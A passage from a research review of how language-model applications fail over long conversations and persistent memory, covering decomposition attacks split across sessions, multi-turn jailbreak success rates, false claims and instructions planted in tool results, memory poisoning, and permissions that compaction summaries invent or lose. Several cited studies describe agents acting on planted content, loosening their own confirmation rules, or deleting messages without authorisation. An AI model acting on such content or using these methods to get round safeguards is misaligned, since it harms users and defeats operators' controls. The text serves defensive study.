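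An operator could rule out every dangerous combination by limiting the application to a list of approved inputs and outputs and checking all the ways to combine them. But this would make the model little more than a lookup table, and the checking would take a lot of computation, since a list of 1,000 approved answers contains more than eight trillion sets of five. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that operators should also rely on ordinary security measures such as access control and user monitoring.

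### Measuring what the answers reveal

In later work, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, stop classifying single answers and measure how much a set of answers reveals. Let $p_0$ be the probability that an adversary assigns to the correct answer to a forbidden question before using the model, and $p_1$ the probability afterwards. The leakage is

$$p_1 \log \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

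If the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the leakage is $0.9 \times \log 9$, or about 1.98 with natural logarithms. If it rises from 0.001 to 0.009, the ratio is the same but the leakage is only about 0.02, because the adversary is still almost certain to be wrong. In tests on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, leakage over a few exchanges was substantial by this measure, although a filter on single messages flagged few of them.

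Suppose a control keeps the expected leakage of any one answer below $\epsilon$, whatever the question. Glukhov and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.3 that $k$ answers then leak at most $k\epsilon$ plus a term for the dependence between the answers. This term is zero if the answers are independent once the secret is fixed.

In the payroll example, the dependence term accounts for most of the leak. The average of four salaries reveals nothing about the fifth if the salaries are unrelated, and the average of all five reveals only a little. Together they reveal it exactly, because both averages include the same four salaries.

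Where the dependence term is zero, an operator can set a budget without reading any history. Keeping the total below 0.5 over 50 questions limits each answer to a leak of at most 0.01. Glukhov and colleagues describe a simple method that returns the real answer with some probability and an empty reply otherwise. If an answer could leak as much as 1, the user gets a real answer only 1% of the time. If empty replies are worthless, the model keeps 1% of its usefulness wherever the operator applies the control.

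A better design might lose less, but Theorem 5.7 caps what an honest user can learn under any control of this kind. The cap is $\epsilon$ plus two allowances, one for the part of the user's question that an answer to the forbidden question would leave open, and one for information that would make an adversary more confident of a permitted conclusion. The loss therefore falls mainly on people whose legitimate questions overlap with forbidden ones, such as a chemist asking about a toxic compound. The cap may not constrain someone planning a holiday at all.

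Glukhov and colleagues compare this with the history of privacy research. Removing names from datasets failed to protect people, because combinations of other attributes could still identify them. Researchers then developed differential privacy, which adds controlled noise so that no individual's record has much effect on the published results. The comparison supports measuring leakage over a set of answers, but the remedy transfers less well because an empty reply is useless to almost everyone, whereas a statistician can still use a slightly wrong average. The operator would also need to know the most that any answer could reveal to any adversary, and nobody can calculate that for a general-purpose chatbot.

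### Whether better models make it worse

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, study decomposition, in which a user splits a forbidden goal into requests that each look permissible. Here the user asks the questions in separate sessions and combines the answers elsewhere. Their theorem compares a deployed model with an ideal one that has learned the patterns in its training data perfectly. It uses these quantities:

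- $k$ is the number of permitted questions.
- $R$ is the deployed composed risk, the probability that combining the deployed model's $k$ answers gives a forbidden result.
- $R^*$ is the reference composed risk, the same probability with answers from the ideal model.
- $\Delta$ is the deployed model's excess loss, which measures how much worse it predicts an answer than the ideal model does, averaged over permitted questions. It is zero for a perfect match.

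When all the questions come from the same distribution, the theorem states that

$$|R - R^*| \le \sqrt{\frac{k\Delta}{2}}$$

With $k = 5$ and $\Delta = 0.004$, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{5 \times 0.004 / 2} = \sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$. If the ideal model's answers gave a forbidden result 30% of the time, the deployed model's would do so between 20% and 40% of the time.

The proof has three steps. First, because the answers come from independent sessions, their excess losses add up to $k\Delta$. Second, combining the answers cannot make the two models easier to tell apart than the answers already do. Third, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, converts the total excess loss into a limit on the difference between two probabilities.

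The weak point is the size of $\Delta$, which covers a whole answer. Researchers usually quote a model's loss per token, but an answer's excess loss is the sum over all its tokens. For five answers of 100 tokens each, the bound is as follows.

| Excess loss per token | $\Delta$ for a 100-token answer | Bound on the difference in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00004 | 0.004 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
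| 0.004 | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.58 |

Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative once it reaches 1. A model with an excess loss of 0.01 per token typically gives the correct next token a probability about 1% lower than the ideal model would. Such a model would be extremely good, but the bound is already uninformative. Lowering the bound to the 0.1 in the worked example would require a shortfall of about 0.004%. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, another standard bound, always stays below 1, but it gives 0.997 for the last row, which is hardly more informative.

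Later training could also keep $\Delta$ large however capable the model becomes, because companies train chatbots to decline some requests and to answer in a particular style, which deliberately moves them away from the patterns in the original data. Liao and colleagues present the theorem as conditional and say it does not show that risk must rise with scale. It gives a reason to expect that a model which imitates its data more closely will also inherit whatever dangerous combinations the data supports, but it does not usefully quantify the effect for a real chatbot.

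Their experiments are more informative about that effect. In the first, they took 100 sets of how-to instructions, broke them into separate facts, and trained small language models on only the facts. Wider models assigned higher probability to the complete instructions, which were not in the training data. To check that this wasn't just because wider models are better in general, Liao and colleagues compared the results with a control built from another 100 sets of instructions. The advantage over the control grew with width. The main text and the appendix describe this control differently. In the appendix, the control models were trained on facts from the other instructions but tested on the original ones, which is the appropriate comparison.

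The second experiment used 600 harmful goals in 12 subject areas. One fixed model turned each goal into five neutral questions and later combined the answers, while eight other models took turns answering. Four LLM judges compared the results in pairs. In both the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, larger models tended to produce answers more useful for the harmful goal. The eight models answered about 90% of the questions without any refusal. GPT-5.2 gave the most partial refusals, at 19%, but these often contained usable information.

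This is moderate evidence that capability matters. Models within a family differ in more than size, the judges often disagreed, and no human experts checked the results. When the judges scored results separately from 0 to 1, even answers from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B averaged 0.85, so either the judges were lenient or the combining model supplied much of the content. Liao and colleagues did not compare the method with asking for the forbidden thing directly or with asking all the questions in one session, so the experiment cannot show how much danger the separate sessions add.

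### Where the answers come together

In all these cases, the rule concerns a set of answers, so a checker needs the whole set to enforce it. If the user asks everything in one session, a check on the accumulated context has the relevant text, which a check on single requests or replies lacks, but it still has to recognise what the answers add up to. If the user spreads the questions over several sessions, the application has to link them, which means storing and searching people's histories. Liao and colleagues propose a tool that retrieves related earlier questions, but they acknowledge that someone could evade it by using several accounts. Brewer and Nash could attach their rule to a person because a bank knows who its analysts are, whereas the operator of a public chatbot often has only an email address.

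The user or another program may also combine the permitted answers outside the application. The application then has no final tool call to stop, so it loses the advantage that Amer and colleagues found in checking actions. An agent that combines the answers itself is easier to control. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of a model that writes instructions for an email tool, which may assemble permitted pieces into a forbidden act. A monitor can check the assembled email before the tool sends it.

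For a company's own documents, the operator can apply the Chinese Wall rule at retrieval, so that a user who has received one client's files cannot get a competitor's. This requires labelled files and reliable identities, but no judgement about the conversation. It does not help with general knowledge the model learned in training, because there are no files to label or withhold.

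## Experiments on how models follow rules as a conversation grows

When nothing outside the model enforces a rule, the operator depends on the model to follow it. Experiments have tested how well models do this as the relevant text builds up in their context. Some study honest users whose instructions arrive over many turns. Others study harmful aims that no single passage states, or false claims inserted into a conversation. These problems have different causes and remedies, so results from one kind of experiment don't carry over to the others.

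### Long conversations with honest users

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested 15 models on 600 ordinary tasks, such as writing a function or solving a maths problem. It split each task's instruction into pieces, and a second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. As controls, the models also received the original instruction in one message and, in a separate test, all the pieces as a list in one message. Ten runs of each combination produced more than 200,000 conversations.

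When models received the pieces together in a list, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so splitting the instruction lost little information. When the pieces arrived over several turns, every model's performance fell, by 39% on average. In a smaller test with two of the models, spreading the instruction over just two turns was enough to lower performance.

Laban and Hayashi also measured how much a model's score varied when it repeated the same task. The score in its best runs (90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between those and its worst runs (10th percentile) more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. The models could often still do the task, but not reliably. They tended to guess the missing details, answer too early, and then build on their own wrong answer. Repeating all the earlier pieces at every turn raised GPT-4o's score only from 59.1 to 65.3, compared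 with 93.0 for the original instruction. One successful run of a long conversation is therefore weak evidence that an application follows its policy.

Those models are now old, but newer work still finds the effect. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small open models to imitate their own single-turn answers, which raised their multi-turn performance to 92–100% of the single-turn level. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that models misread what the user wants rather than lack the ability to do the task. Both papers suggest that much of the loss comes from learned behavior that developers can change.

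In *ToolTurns* (2026), which tests models that use tools, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. This drop is much smaller than the one Laban and Hayashi found, but the follow-ups were new requests that built on the conversation rather than missing pieces of the first one. Some of the drop may also come from the scoring, because the judge did not receive the tool results from earlier requests and could treat reused information as made up.

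A standing rule resembles a security policy more than a task given in pieces does. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,400 scripted conversations of 50 turns, with rules taken from real chats, such as "Don't use any pronouns". A language model judged whether each reply obeyed every rule in force at that point. Between the first and last turns, average accuracy fell by 26% with one rule, by 38% with three rules given at the start, and by 63% when the user added the rules one after another. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, declined much less with one rule but still ended below 60% accuracy with three.

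Accuracy returned to its first-turn level whenever the user replaced the old rule with a new one, even at turn 41. A long history therefore doesn't by itself stop a model from following a new rule, though accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than it had at the start. Canaverde and colleagues did not test whether repeating the same rule would also restore accuracy. All their rules concern style or format, and a model may keep following a ban on revealing customer data more reliably than a ban on pronouns.

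In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) found that forgetting does not explain why models follow rules less closely as a conversation grows. In 2,116 runs, seven models wrote research proposals under a brief with five to eight firm limits. Some runs produced a proposal in one reply. Others had six turns, in which the user either said only "Continue" or kept asking for more novelty and more components. On a four-point scale, adherence to the limits averaged 3.77 in the single-reply runs, 3.66 when the user said only "Continue" and 3.45 when the user kept asking for more. The number of turns alone explains about a third of the drop, and probably less, because a stricter judge scored one model's "Continue" runs.

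Kruthof also asked the models, in a side conversation, to restate the limits. They did so with 97.3% accuracy even as their proposals departed from them. The share of pressured runs that broke or stretched a correctly restated limit depended heavily on the judge. It ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, and from 42.1% to 98.7% with GPT-5.4 as judge. Human raters found outright violations in 7.7% of the single-reply proposals they checked and 36.6% of the pressured ones. Making the models stop twice during the conversation to reflect on the brief left average adherence almost unchanged, at 3.46.

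A model's ability to recite a policy is therefore poor evidence that it will comply. But in Kruthof's experiment the same user set the limits and asked for the additions, so a model could reasonably have taken a later request as permission to relax an earlier limit. A customer talking to a bank's chatbot has no authority to relax the bank's rules.

### Harmful aims that the model has to infer

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) studied a form of decomposition in which all the parts of a harmful request end up in one context. The study used 100 harmful requests from a public test set. In the control condition, the request appeared word for word in the text. In three other conditions, the text contained only incomplete parts, which the model had to combine to work out the aim. Each condition was tested at three context lengths, making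 1,200 test cases for each of 15 models.

The table shows the share of responses judged safe, averaged over the models. An automated judge counted a response as unsafe only if it fully carried out the harmful aim, so some partly harmful answers count as safe.

| Unrelated text added | Aim stated outright | Aim split into parts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 55% |
| Up to 16,000 tokens | 96% | 43% |
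| Up to 64,000 tokens | 95% | 42% |

Splitting the aim caused a 45-point drop even with no added text, and the longest context caused a further 13-point drop, so the need to infer the aim mattered more than the length.

Poor comprehension cannot explain these failures, since a model could hardly carry out the harmful aim without combining the parts. Fu and colleagues confirmed this with harmless tasks split in the same ways. GPT-oss-20b worked out 95–100% of them, yet at the longest length it avoided carrying out the harmful aim in only 40% of the cases with the most complex splitting. Models seem to apply their refusal training more reliably to harmful requests that are stated directly than to harmful aims they have to infer.

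The size of the problem varies widely between models. At the longest length, GPT-5.2 avoided carrying out the split aims in 78% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash in only 6%. More computation before answering helped GPT-oss-120b, whose rate at that length rose from 12% at low reasoning effort to 63% at high effort. Extra safety training made a small model safer but also made it refuse more harmless requests. One method cut its unsafe responses to split aims from 66% to 18% but raised its refusals of harmless requests from 1.6% to 41.2%. A second method cut unsafe responses to 45% and raised those refusals to 36.4%.

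Each test case was one long prompt, so the experiment shows the effect of text accumulating in the context, whether or not it arrived over several turns. It also suggests that a checker built on a similar model could have the same weakness when it reads the whole context.

### Altered histories

Anyone who can change an application's stored copy of a conversation can change what the model reads. In *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination*, Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues (2026) gave three models false versions of ten facts, such as the sum of one and one. They varied how each false claim appeared and ran 500 15-turn conversations with each model. The next table shows the share of replies that affirmed the false claim, from the turn where it appeared to the end of the conversation.

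| How the false claim appeared | GPT-5.4 Mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the model's own earlier reply, rewritten | 0% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| As an argument in the latest prompt | 0% | 3.6% | 5.6% |
| As a paper cited by the user | 0% | 23.5% | 8.0% |
| As a verified retrieval result | 0% | 68.2% | 15.8% |
| With an instruction to treat it as true | 0% | 94.0% | 84.2% |

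Only the first row involves a falsified history, and it almost never misled the models. In the other rows, the false claim was in the latest prompt. Instructions were by far the most effective, although a model told to treat a claim as true may be obeying without being misled.

Gemini never returned to the correct fact in 26.1% of the conversations in which it affirmed the claim at least once, compared with 5.5% for GLM. In more than 80% of the conversations where the model did recover, it later relapsed. But most first errors came in the immediate reply to the altered prompt, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that repetition gradually makes a model more likely to err.

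Giovanny and colleagues also tried a simple defence, in which the application stores a cryptographic fingerprint of the conversation history and restores a clean copy if the history no longer matches the fingerprint. This caught all 20 rewritten histories in their test, but it did not catch claims made in the latest prompt, because those left the history intact.

The low rates in the first row come from tests on facts that models know well from training. A model can't learn from training whether a user approved a payment last week or which account a supplier uses, so a forged record of either could be much more convincing than a false sum. The ten repeats of each test also add little to the sample, because they used a setting that makes a model's replies nearly identical. That leaves about 50 distinct tests per model.

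### Manipulation over several turns, or just more attempts

*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) reports that in a 2024 study by Li and co-authors, multi-turn conversations written by people overcame models' safeguards more than 70% of the time on a standard set of harmful requests. More recent models do better, but multi-turn attacks still succeed more often than single messages. Cisco, which sells AI security products, reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2.19% of the time with a single message and 11.16% over several turns, compared with 2.74% and 24.68% for GPT-5.4. Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate was about 45 percentage points lower with reasoning turned on.

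It is tempting to conclude that the accumulated context weakened these models. But a conversation also gives an attacker more attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^5 \approx 0.41$$

So the success rate rises from 10% to 41% even if the model ignores everything said earlier. On the same assumption, five attempts at Claude Opus 4.5's single-message rate would give 10.5%, and ten attempts at GPT-5.4's would give 24.3%. Both are close to the multi-turn figures Cisco reports.

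This arithmetic shows only that repeated attempts could be enough, because real attempts are rarely independent. If a model always complies with one request in ten and always refuses the rest, trying each request five times still succeeds for only 10% of them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore treats single-attempt, repeated-attempt and multi-turn success rates as different quantities that don't belong on one scale.

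*SEMA-Auto* (2026) points out that an attack that can succeed at any turn can only be compared fairly with a single-message attacker that gets the same number of attempts. *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that one multi-turn method may beat another only because it has a larger search budget.

*APort Vault* (2026), which tested agents that make payments, shows how misleading an overall success rate can be. Across seven categories of attack, it recorded 10 successes in about 38,000 single-turn attempts and 130 in about 36,000 multi-turn ones. One technique, forged receipts, accounted for nearly all of the difference. Without that technique's category, the counts were 9 and 18. In another part of the benchmark, where the setup told the model to call the payment tool, about half of the 3,408 multi-turn outcomes were payments on the first turn, before any persuasion could take place.

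*MultiBreak* (2026) allowed one multi-turn attempt and one single-message attempt and still found more failures in the multi-turn conversations, so extra attempts are unlikely to fully explain the difference.

To separate the two explanations, a researcher could give two attackers the same aims, the same number of messages and the same judge. Both would read all the model's replies, so they could learn equally from refusals. One would send each message in a fresh session, and the other would send them all in one session. A higher success rate in the single session would be due to the accumulated context. The researcher could also resend each successful final message without its history. If the model still complied, the earlier turns were not needed.

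Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish attacks that scatter their intent over a conversation from repeated attempts that a checker can judge one by one, in *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks*. To defend against repeated attempts, an operator can improve the filter on single messages and limit how often a user may try again. Only scattered intent requires a checker that evaluates the whole conversation.

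### Current models and real users

Developers now report multi-turn tests alongside single-turn ones. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, policy experts described a user's persona, aims and tactics, and another Claude model played that user. A conversation passed only if the tested model behaved appropriately throughout, so each turn was another chance to fail. If lapses were independent, a model that behaved well in 99% of turns would pass only about 90% of ten-turn conversations.

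In single-turn tests without a system prompt, the model avoided helping with 94.67% of harmful requests. On the company's chat service, which adds safety instructions, the figure was 99.53%. In multi-turn tests without those instructions, the model did about as well as its predecessor overall, but worse on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. Adding the instructions improved these results too, though reviewers noted that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

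Improvements over time are hard to measure because the tests also change. *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model responded appropriately 94% of the time in multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 64% for Claude Opus 4.6, but attributes the gain to updated graders. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in severe cases where the danger emerges from the broader context rather than an explicit request.

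Most of these experiments rely on simulated users or fixed scripts, which make the comparisons possible. Laban and Hayashi, for example, could give a model the same information in one message and in several. But they acknowledge that their conversations do not represent how people talk to chatbots. They expect models to do worse in real conversations, because their simulated user always had the missing details and never strayed from the subject. However, a real user might notice a wrong answer and start again.

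*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses questions from real patients. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on a patient's first question to 59.0 on the next, and the other models' scores also fell. This suggests the decline is not just a product of artificial dialogue. However, the two scores come from different questions, and follow-ups may be harder to answer.

Laboratory experiments can estimate how often a determined attacker succeeds. But the expected loss that Amer and colleagues calculate also depends on the probability that a given user is an attacker, which simulated conversations do not provide.

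## Experiments on planted content in memory and retrieved documents

An outsider who cannot join a conversation may still be able to send an email or edit a web page that the application reads. For that text to do harm in a later session, the application has to store it, retrieve it for a new task, and act on it.

Experiments need to measure these three stages separately, because their rates multiply. Suppose an application stores 90% of planted statements, retrieves half of the stored ones during later tasks, and acts on 40% of the ones it retrieves. The overall rate of harm is

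$$0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.18$$

A 90% storage rate can therefore result in an 18% harm rate. Halving any one of the three rates would halve the harm rate, so a defence can target whichever stage is easiest. Multiplying the rates is valid only if each is measured on just the cases that got through the previous stage.

### Delayed memory poisoning, stage by stage

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., ICML 2026) tested six models against an attacker who controls a document that the user asks an assistant to read. The attacker wants the assistant to store a false memory about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand, but has no access to the memory store and takes no part in later sessions.

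The storage test used 700 pairs, each made up of a document and a false memory. For the other two stages, the researchers put 400 of the false memories into a store alongside harmless ones and started new sessions. Half of the new tasks were on a related subject. A language model judged whether each stored memory had the intended meaning and whether it later influenced the assistant.

The table covers false memories meant to change an agent's actions, with related tasks and with models that write their own memories.

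| Model | Stored | Retrieved | Acted on once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored too few false memories to measure the later stages on those alone, so Pulipaka and colleagues gave every model the same ones. Its 60% in the last column therefore describes a situation that rarely arose. Multiplying its three rates gives about 4%. The same calculation gives 79% for GPT-5.4, but the highest end-to-end rate they report for any model on these tasks is 66%. The product is only a rough estimate because the separate rates come from different sets of cases.

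The study's best-known figure, in the last column of the table, is that false memories led to the attacker's intended actions in 60–89% of tests where the assistant had already retrieved the memory. The abstract on ICML's website instead gives it as a share of successful injections, which would be a stronger result.

Planted memories were much less of a risk in unrelated tasks than in related ones. Assistants retrieved the false memory in 13–18% of unrelated agent tasks, and the end-to-end rate was at most 5%. In ordinary conversations, false preferences influenced the assistant end to end in 41–74% of related cases and at most 1% of unrelated ones.

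Some applications use a separate model to decide what to remember. In a smaller test, the choice of this memory model mattered more than the choice of assistant. As memory models, Claude Haiku 4.5 stored 24% of the false memories and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stored 64%, averaged over the six assistants. The memory model received the user's question and the assistant's reply but not the document, so any false statement reached it in the assistant's words.

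The study also shows that a fixed test can quickly go out of date. An older published attack got GPT-5.5 to store only 4.2% of false preferences and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to store none. The new attack raised these rates to 99.8% and 64.2%. A benchmark built on the older attack would have rated GPT-5.5 as nearly immune. Later models may likewise learn to resist the new attack without becoming safe against the next one.

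Carefully tuned instructions not to form memories from documents cut Kimi K2.6's storage rate for false preferences from 95% to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to those instructions raised it to 64.6%. With the same defence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stored no false preferences under either attack.

### AgentDojo, and tests over many sessions

Much of the research on planted instructions uses AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and co-authors published in 2024. It has 97 user tasks in four tool suites, which cover office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. For each task, a program checks whether the agent did what the user wanted. A separate check determines whether the agent carried out an instruction planted in a tool result, so usefulness and resistance get separate scores.

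An AgentDojo test normally takes place within one session. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) joined AgentDojo tasks into 155 sequences of 3 to 60 sessions. They attached hostile text to one tool result, usually in the first session, and did not intervene again. Every later session started with only what the memory system retrieved in its context, so the text could affect those sessions only through memory.

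The next table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna on sequences that stay within one suite. The retrieval column is a share of all later tasks, including those in runs where the system had stored nothing, so multiplying it by the next column gives the share of later tasks affected.

| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on once retrieved | Later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once |
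|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 23% | 21% | 46% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 23% | 8% | 25% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 24% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 14% | 8% | 15% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 24% | 20% | 39% |

Four of the systems stored the text almost every time, yet the share of later tasks affected ranged from 8% to 21%. Most of that difference arose at retrieval. In one run the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the hostile text word for word, but the short facts it returned to the agent omitted that text. When the researchers tuned the text to each memory system, the share of tasks affected rose for all five and tripled to 46% for Letta.

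These tests began with an empty memory, which favours the attacker because little else competes for retrieval. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with about 50 earlier harmless sessions already in memory, using sequences that mixed all four suites. Letta was no longer affected. For Memora, only 5% of tasks were affected, but at least one later task went wrong in 45% of runs. A low rate per task can still add up when the same memory is used for months.

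*MemPoison* (2026) likewise found that larger memory stores dilute hostile records without making them harmless. With 500 records in memory, the paper's measure of corrupted behaviour was still 39–44%. For one of the two systems tested, the rate was about 21% when searching by meaning alone, lower than when searching by meaning and keywords together.

An agent that acts on a planted memory may also record what it did, which creates a second memory with the same effect. In the runs in the table, 18–40% of the sessions that retrieved hostile content got at least some of it from these later entries. Deleting the original memory would not have removed the later ones.

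### Poisoned document collections

Research on poisoned retrieval collections predates most of this work on memory. A hostile document in a company's files or on the web can change an application's answer just as a false memory can, and it can affect every user whose question retrieves it.

According to Yang and colleagues, early experiments either used a fixed collection or made strong assumptions about how the hostile text got in. Pulipaka and colleagues note that some assumed the attacker could write directly to the collection. Success rates from such experiments leave out the first stage, getting the text into the collection. They apply only where outsiders can add or edit documents, as they can in a public wiki or a support inbox but perhaps not in a law firm's archive.

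Policy is easier to enforce on a document collection than on memory in one respect. Documents normally keep their file names, authors and dates, so an application can restrict retrieval to trusted sources. A memory usually lacks this information unless the developer adds it.

### Drift without an attacker

Memory can also go wrong when nobody attacks it. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) examines whether everyday use leads OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to write itself looser rules about asking for confirmation, using tools and acting alone. OpenClaw keeps its long-term memory and standing instructions in text files that it can edit.

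They generated 70 routine conversations of 24 turns in English and Chinese, covering five kinds of assistance and seven patterns of interaction, such as gradual erosion of confirmation. They then made four versions of each conversation with a single prompt injection added, for 350 cases in all. Four models ran every case three times, starting from clean files each time.

A set of rules then scored the edits to the files. Each changed file got three severity ratings from 0 to 3, one each for weaker confirmation, wider tool use and unchecked autonomy. A file's score is the average of its three ratings multiplied by a weight from 1 to 3 for the file's importance, and the total is the sum of the file scores. For example, an edit to the main memory file (weight 3) with ratings of 2, 1 and 0 adds $3 \times (2+1+0)/3 = 3$ points.

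| Model | Routine conversation | Range over the four injected versions |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.52 | 4.03–4.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.47 | 5.03–5.96 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.66 | 5.73–7.06 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.90 | 3.66–4.96 |

The injected versions contain the same routine conversation, so most of their score probably comes from it. For every model, at least one injected version scored lower than the conversation without an injection.

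The score measures only what the agent wrote. A looser rule in a file makes the agent more likely to skip a confirmation later, but Xu and colleagues did not measure how often that happens. In a small check with human raters, the score flagged 87% of the edits that most raters considered risky, but also many that they considered minor. The conversations were also synthetic. Fifty that were based on real users' chats scored lower, though still well above zero.

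It is hard to write a rule against this kind of drift. Suppose a user tells an agent not to bother asking before it sends this week's reminders. The agent could accurately note that the user waived confirmation for this week's reminders, or it could overgeneralise and note that the user prefers not to be asked about emails. A ban on storing anything about confirmation would block both notes, while a check on the source would pass both, because both come from something the user said. The checker has to judge how far the user meant the permission to extend, which the user may never have specified.

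StateGuard, Xu and colleagues' own defence, compares the files before and after each interaction, gives the changed text to one or three auditor models, and undoes the edits they judge risky. The best version used three auditors and instructions about the three kinds of drift. It cut the average score to between 0.03 and 0.14 and missed only 4–5% of risky edits, for less than half a US cent per run, but it also undid 49–61% of the harmless edits. A simpler filter that looks for unusual wording missed at least 90% of the risky edits, because they read like normal notes.

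The researchers suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful edits instead of undoing them. With so many false alarms, users might soon approve every edit without reading it. For the most dangerous actions, it would be safer to keep the confirmation setting where only the user can change it.

Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, did follow such errors through to the agent's actions. In one case, an approver lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a supplier, then narrows the permission to lunches. Later, an accounting record with no authority over permissions lists the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The model that maintains the memory adds refreshments to the permission, and the agent places an order that nobody authorised.

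Seven models wrote memories from histories like this, and two other models acted on them. Both acting models had made no errors when given correct memories. When the writing models produced the memory in one pass from the full history, the acting models carried out about 1% of unauthorised requests. When the writing models updated the memory piece by piece, as a long-running agent does, the acting models carried out 15% of unauthorised requests with free-text memories and 28% with structured ones.

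An instruction to record only permissions from an authorised approver helped with structured memories in purchasing and finance, but in cybersecurity it raised the rate from 10.5% to 20.4%. Rebuilding the memory from the full history was more reliable, but the next few updates could introduce new errors.

### How summaries lose the source of a statement

Compaction can also hide where content came from. Suppose a supplier's email contains an account number. The trace labels that number as part of a tool result, but the summary may contain only "supplier's account" and the number. Once the application discards the email, the supplier's claim looks like the system's own note.

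*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a summary as a new text in another voice, which can change what seems settled and how cautious the agent should be. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), each further compaction works from the previous one's output, so it can only discard more. The agent can't recover a lost source from its context, though the application could keep the original trace elsewhere.

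Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. They wrote pairs of histories that contain the same claim. In one, the user states the claim, and in the other it comes from a source that should not authorise the later action, such as a third-party report. They then had seven models turn the histories into memories under seven sets of instructions, most based on existing memory products.

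On average, the models dropped 74.0% of the claims that the user had never endorsed. They stored 8.2% with their limited status intact and 17.8% as though they had more authority than their source allowed. The models therefore overstated the authority of about two-thirds of the claims they stored.

Agents that received a memory without its source took the forbidden action 50.3% of the time, about as often as when the user had authorised it. Mentioning the source in the memory's text reduced this only to 40.5%, whereas a correct structured label reduced it to 5.8%. In a full test from history to action, which included the claims that the model dropped, the rate without labels was 16.9%.

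Summaries can also add permissions that nobody gave. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Wenhui Chu (2026) had two small open models summarise their own work partway through a task, with no attacker involved. AI readers confirmed a false approval in 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's. These are minimum figures, because the readers examined only summaries that a rule-based filter had flagged. Agents that continued from summaries with false approvals took an unauthorised action in 24 of 120 runs. This fell to 7 when neutral filler replaced the false sentences, although a later set of runs showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48. Compaction can also lose a restriction. Cerruti and colleagues describe an email agent that deleted over two hundred messages after this happened.

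The loss of provenance also undermines checks outside the model. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the software inserted the summary as a user message. A checker that looks in the latest user message for the user's authorisation would read the model's summary instead.

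Fei and colleagues tested the consequences with Progent, which works out from the user's request which tool calls to allow. Progent normally does this once per session, but they had it do so for every request, because otherwise agents could finish few later tasks. In their test, the user gives the landlord's account number and asks about a notice, which contains a different account number but no instruction. After compaction summarizes the conversation, the user asks the agent to pay the rent. When Progent derived permissions from the summary, they allowed a payment to the notice's account in 290 of 320 cases, compared with none when it derived them from the user's own messages.

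Newer models caught planted instructions, marking the attacker's details as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept them. But when the attacker wrote the same details as ordinary data, the models mostly passed them on unmarked. The invoice fraud works the same way, and a benchmark of only planted instructions would miss it.

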